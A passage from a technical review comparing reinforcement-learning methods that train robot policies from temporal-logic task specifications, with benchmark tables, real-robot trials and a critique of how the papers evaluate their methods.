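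- the same algorithm with a recurrent network, which gives the policy a memory

VDPPO did better than the other four methods as the chains grew, and also when the robot could visit the targets in any order. In the any-order tasks, every method, including VDPPO, handled a single target but got worse with more of them.

Three further tasks had 18 to 39 state variables. In the first, a team of robots herds others to a target; in the second, a team makes deliveries indefinitely; and in the third, a robot arm handles a cube and a drawer. VDPPO had the highest success rate on all three by a wide margin. The other methods were too cautious on the team tasks, and on the arm task they managed the early steps but not the whole sequence.

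Sharpless and colleagues trained each method three times, with different random seeds, and tested it from 256 starting conditions. That is enough starting conditions to estimate well how a trained policy performs, but three training runs are too few to reliably estimate how often training fails. If training failed one time in five, all three runs would still succeed about half the time.

VDPPO's policies also ran on real robots. In the herding trial, a small Crazyflie drone and a four-legged Unitree Go2 had to drive three "sheep" drones through a narrow gap to a target and keep them there, without collisions. The herders divided the work without being programmed to. The drone flew through the gap to collect the herd, while the slower quadruped waited on the other side and later blocked the sheep from spreading out.

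In the delivery trial, two drones had to keep visiting targets that jumped to new places, and keep returning to the quadruped for supplies. Obstacles confined the quadruped to the middle of the arena, where the drones were not allowed to fly. It learned to move towards whichever drone would need it next, and the robots completed their deliveries without crashing. The main text gives no success rate for either trial, so the trials show that the policies can work outside a simulator but not how often they do. In another test, So and colleagues flew a Crazyflie drone, once with an unsafe policy and then with two filtered versions of it. One filter enforced only safety, and the other enforced the whole specification.

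ACQL succeeded on 85 to 100 per cent of simulated reach-avoid runs. Manganaris and colleagues also ran one of its policies on a real six-joint arm, which had to reach goals inside a cluttered space like a storage cabinet. They compared ACQL with reward machines and the Logical Options Framework, but VDPPO's tests did not include ACQL, so ACQL's and VDPPO's results can't be ranked against each other.

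### Temporal Behavior Trees

In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) write a task as a tree. The leaves are signal temporal logic formulas such as F q or G ¬O. The inner nodes combine them in sequence, in parallel, as alternatives or as a number of repetitions. The running example becomes a parallel node with one branch for "F q, then F p" and another for G ¬O. A parallel node can also require only some of its branches, such as three targets out of five, which takes a much longer formula in LTL.

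Like SPECTRL's semicolon, a sequence node splits the run at the point that gives the best score, so a safety clause attached only to the second step has the same loophole. To cover the whole run, the designer has to put the clause in parallel with the entire sequence.

Their method, TBTCL, trains one policy in stages. It begins with the leaves and moves on to larger parts of the tree once the policy succeeds on at least 80 per cent of recent runs or reaches a small positive average score. The last stage is the whole task. For a task like "reach p and never enter O", the reward at each step is

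$$r_t = \alpha\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) + \beta\,\min(0,\ \text{current score of "avoid O"}),$$

where Φ_t is the robustness score of the run so far, and α and β are weights that the designer chooses. The second term is there because the score of G ¬O can't recover from a violation, so the first term gives the robot no reason to leave O. With β = 0.5, every step spent half a metre inside O costs 0.25, and the robot can stop the loss by driving out.

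Krsmanović and Finkbeiner trained each method 20 times on six tasks, for two million steps each time, and tested every policy on 100 runs. Four tasks took place on a version of LetterWorld, and two in PointNav, where a point with momentum moves on an open floor with round hazards. The table shows the average success rates:

| Method | Grid: one target | Grid: two in order | Grid: three patrol rounds | Grid: reach-avoid | PointNav: one target | PointNav: reach-avoid |
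|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBTCL | 100% | 100% | 99% | 85% | 100% | 64% |
| Robustness reward, no stages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% | 100% | 0% |
| AGCL (stages from an automaton) | 100% | 50% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRL | 100% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 24% | 0% |
| Reward only at completion | 100% | 2% | 0% | 38% | 24% | 0% |
| Reward from a Büchi automaton | 100% | 95% | 40% | 45% | 70% | 14% |

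SPECTRL's results are almost the same as those for a plain reward at completion. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner describe their SPECTRL baseline as having a sparse reward, whereas the original SPECTRL gives credit for unfinished runs because agents learn so little from sparse rewards. The zeros are therefore better evidence about sparse rewards than about SPECTRL. The comparison also omits DiRL, SPECTRL's successor. None of the six tasks combines an order with a safety clause, so even the robot's task of reaching q and then p while avoiding O is harder than any task in the table.

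The 64 per cent in PointNav is an average over very different policies. Eight of the 20 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time, two produced one that never succeeded, and the other ten fell in between. A designer would therefore benefit from training several policies and testing each one. At that rate, three runs have about a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one policy that succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time.

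TBTCL can also show where a policy fails, because it can score each leaf of the tree on its own part of the run. The 12 weaker policies most often had trouble avoiding the hazard, and six had trouble reaching the target.

The researchers then removed one component at a time. In PointNav, success fell from 64 per cent to 0 without the safety term and to 37 per cent without the stages. They call the stages "essential" for balancing safety and progress, but the safety term had a larger effect. The robustness reward without stages scored 0 in the main table, and adding the safety term raised this to 37 per cent. In the grid, removing the safety term made no difference because a collision ends the run before the robot can spend a step inside an obstacle.

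The safety term also reintroduces a penalty weight that someone has to choose. In PointNav, the success rate was 20 per cent with β = 0.1, 64 per cent with 0.5 and 72 per cent with 1. The best value of α differed between environments. Increasing α from 5 to 10 raised the success rate from 85 to 98 per cent on the grid's reach-avoid task, but lowered it from 64 to 47 per cent in PointNav.

Changing the discount factor on Φ_t did the most damage. The formula above omits this factor, which is 1 by default. When Krsmanović and Finkbeiner set it to 0.995, the learner's own discount factor, success in PointNav fell to 0, even though their analysis then describes exactly the return that the learner estimates. One possible reason is that the robot now gets a positive reward for waiting. If the score so far is −5 and α = 5, a step without progress gives a reward of 5 × (0.995 × (−5) + 5) = 0.125.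 Over a whole run these rewards cancel out, but early in training they can teach the robot to stand still.

### Formulas the policy never trained on

Guo and colleagues built SpecRLBench to test policies that take the task as an input. It has 19 variants of three environments: LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a robot arm that moves among coloured regions of space. The researchers used each method's official code, gave all methods networks of the same size and trained them for 15 million steps. Each result is an average over five training runs, with 100 test runs for each.

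They tested familiar formulas, which come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and unseen ones. One familiar formula in ZoneEnv is to reach magenta while avoiding green and yellow, then blue while avoiding green. An unseen one is to reach blue or magenta while avoiding green, then yellow while still avoiding green, then blue, then magenta while avoiding yellow, then blue again. These are the results in ZoneEnv:

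| Method | Success, familiar | Success, unseen | Violation, unseen | Neither, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 11% | 26% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 1% | 3% |

GCRL-LTL had the second-lowest violation rate, after GenZ-LTL, partly because many of its runs timed out. Among runs that ended in success or violation, GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL each violated the safety clause about 15 per cent of the time.

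Every method did worse on the unseen formulas, and Guo and colleagues explain this by formulas with new structures or longer sequences than those in training. These two causes are worth separating, because a longer task is harder even for a policy that understands it perfectly. The unseen formulas in ZoneEnv have five targets each, and the familiar ones have 2.6 on average. If each target carries the same chance of success, a success rate P on the familiar formulas should become P^(5/2.6) on the unseen ones:

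| Method | Expected from length alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 35% | 4% |
| GCRL-LTL | 73% | 63% |
| RAD-embeddings | 85% | 69% |
| DeepLTL | 72% | 71% |
| GenZ-LTL | 96% | 96% |

By this rough calculation, length alone can account for the decline of DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL. LTL2Action declined far more than length would explain, which suggests that it did not generalize to the new formulas. The time limit may explain part of the gap for GCRL-LTL and RAD-embeddings, since their successful runs took more than 700 of the 1,000 steps allowed.

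GenZ-LTL had the highest success rate in both environments, with 94 per cent on unseen formulas in LetterWorld and 100 per cent with the robot arm. Its violation rate was 0 to the nearest per cent. RAD-embeddings did better than DeepLTL in LetterWorld (79 against 70 per cent) but worse with the robot arm (75 against 95 per cent). LTL2Action completed at most 1 per cent of runs in either environment.

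In SpecRLBench, GenZ-LTL didn't take longer routes than DeepLTL, even though it handles one subgoal at a time and DeepLTL plans for the whole sequence. On ZoneEnv's familiar formulas, successful runs took 253 steps with GenZ-LTL and 273 with DeepLTL, a difference well within the variation between training runs. On unseen formulas, they took 499 and 565 steps, respectively.

### Endless tasks

The gap between the methods is widest on tasks that never end. Guo and colleagues tested three kinds, all with regions that the robot must never enter. In a response task, each visit to one region obliges the robot to go on to another. A patrol task asks it to keep visiting several regions, and a staying task asks it to settle in one region for good. The table gives the violation rates:

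| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, response | 47% | 21% | 1% |
| LetterWorld, patrol | 56% | 37% | 3% |
| ZoneEnv, response | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| ZoneEnv, patrol | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| ZoneEnv, staying | 23% | 17% | 4% |
| Robot arm, response | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| Robot arm, patrol | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| Robot arm, staying | 18% | 3% | 0% |

GenZ-LTL made progress on the patrol tasks while keeping its violation rates low. On its safe runs in ZoneEnv, it reached accepting states 55 times on average, compared with 45 for DeepLTL and 30 for GCRL-LTL. In LetterWorld, the averages were 50, 13 and 2.

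Progress on the task changes how to interpret the last row. For staying tasks, the researchers' earlier GenZ-LTL paper counts how many consecutive steps the robot has spent in the target region when the run ends. GenZ-LTL averaged about 8,000 steps in ZoneEnv but only 1 with the arm, where DeepLTL averaged 0.8 and GCRL-LTL 1.9. If the benchmark counts steps in the same way, none of the three methods learned to hold the arm in place, and a violation rate of 0 with the arm means only that it avoided violations while failing at its task.

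### Longer tasks, more hazards and harder robots

To see what makes a formula difficult, Guo and colleagues varied the number of steps in LetterWorld tasks from 2 to 10. When there was nothing to avoid, success rates for LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL fell steadily as steps were added. When the robot had to avoid more letters on the way to each target, violations rose sharply for every method except GenZ-LTL. GenZ-LTL kept the lowest violation rate but completed fewer tasks, because a strict safety constraint makes tasks harder to complete when there is less free space. The grid is small enough that the researchers could also compute the shortest possible route, and every method took a longer one on tasks with letters to avoid.

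Guo and colleagues had already tested sequences of up to 12 steps in ZoneEnv in the GenZ-LTL paper, with twice the usual time limit. LTL2Action did better than DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL when the robot had nothing to avoid. A plain chain of targets produces a simple formula tree, however long it is, whereas the unseen formulas of SpecRLBench mix chains with prohibitions. This difference probably explains why LTL2Action can do well on long sequences in one test but complete 4 per cent of tasks in another. Guo and colleagues also varied the size of the coloured regions and the number per colour. All methods were less successful when the regions were larger or more numerous, and GenZ-LTL remained the safest.

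In SpecRLBench, success fell and violations rose when a wheeled car replaced the simple point robot, and again when a four-legged walker replaced the car. The same happened when camera images replaced distance sensors, when the robot could not see as far, when the regions moved, and when the formula applied to the whole robot arm instead of only its gripper. All these tests used familiar formulas, so a designer who needs a walking robot to follow unseen formulas using camera images should expect worse results than those in the tables.

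Guo and colleagues tested two robots on the same floor, reusing policies trained on a single robot. A central program followed the automaton for the joint formula and gave each robot its next subgoal. When each robot had its own targets, GenZ-LTL completed 80 per cent of tasks and DeepLTL 63 per cent. When both robots had to be in the same kind of region at the same time, the rates fell to 69 per cent for GenZ-LTL and 51 per cent for DeepLTL.

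Violations were rare on these joint tasks, at 1 and 2 per cent, so most failures were timeouts. These probably happened because neither robot knows what the other is doing, so one may leave the region before the other arrives. On endless tasks for two robots, GenZ-LTL broke the safety clause on 6 to 8 per cent of runs, GCRL-LTL on 25 to 27 per cent and DeepLTL on 17 to 48 per cent. All these figures exclude crashes between the robots, which the benchmark ignores.

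### Safe-Comp's grid worlds

Chen and colleagues tested Safe-Comp, the method that switches between a direct and a safe policy, in small grid worlds where only the agent moves and actions never fail. One test used DiRL's task of visiting q or r and then p without entering O, on a floor of nine rooms. The planner chose the better of q and r and finished in 37 steps. The other choice would have taken at least 20 more.

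In an office grid, the agent picked the nearer of two coffee machines. In another task, it fetched both coffee and mail in the best order before going to the office. Ten more tasks, such as collecting wood and iron to make an axe, came from a grid based on the game Minecraft. Chen and colleagues also added a third dimension, which could stand for height or battery charge, and the agent passed above a forbidden region to reach its goal.

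These tests show single runs and don't measure a success rate. In a deterministic environment, one run is enough to show whether the policy works from that starting cell, but not whether it works from other cells or on robots that slip. No competing method was run on the same grids, so it is hard to tell how difficult the tasks were.

### Why the figures differ between papers

On the four harder ZoneEnv formulas in the GenZ-LTL paper, DeepLTL succeeded on 87 per cent of runs and had a violation rate of 3 per cent. On the unseen formulas in SpecRLBench, it succeeded on 71 per cent of runs and had a violation rate of 13 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the formulas. Three of the four in the GenZ-LTL paper begin with "eventually", so a robot that makes a mistake can always start again, and no finite run can violate them. The 3 per cent is the average of 0 on those three and 12 per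 cent on the fourth. DeepLTL succeeded on 78 per cent of runs on the fourth formula, which is not far from its result in SpecRLBench, where every unseen formula can be violated in a finite run.

Guo and colleagues list violation rates of 8 to 11 per cent for GCRL-LTL on the same three formulas, though no finite run can violate them. The count may include runs where the robot left the route that GCRL-LTL had planned, which is a different failure from entering a forbidden region. GCRL-LTL's violation rates on endless tasks don't have this problem, because the researchers counted only visits to regions that the formula always forbids.

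Both papers test a patrol formula that requires the agent to keep visiting blue and green and never enter yellow or magenta. In the GenZ-LTL paper, the violation rates on this formula were 37 per cent for GCRL-LTL, 39 per cent for DeepLTL and 7 per cent for GenZ-LTL. SpecRLBench reports average rates across this formula and two similar ones of 46, 34 and 4 per cent, respectively. GenZ-LTL has a large advantage in both papers, but the same four researchers wrote them, and GenZ-LTL is their own method. They chose the formulas, the training budget and the settings for the competing methods, so a test by another group would be stronger evidence than a second one by them.

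SpecRLBench runs five methods on the same tests, but the papers on policies trained on one formula have few comparisons in common. TBTCL was not compared with ACQL or VDPPO, and VDPPO was not compared with SPECTRL or DiRL. The names of environments are also an unreliable guide to whether results are comparable. Guo and colleagues place two copies of each of 12 letters at random in every episode of LetterWorld, so the policy has to look for them. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use grids with named target cells and give the agent only its own position. Success rates of 85 per cent in one and 94 per cent in the other are therefore not comparable.

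The baselines rarely include well-tuned hand-written rewards, and almost all the tests use simulated navigation, where the simulator supplies perfect labels. Guo and colleagues name the abstract environments and limited set of formulas as weaknesses of their benchmark. The best results depend most on perfect labels. For example, GenZ-LTL violated the safety clause in about 1 per cent of runs on unseen formulas in ZoneEnv. If a real robot's camera missed a forbidden region in another 1 per cent of runs and the robot drove into it each time, the violation rate would roughly double.
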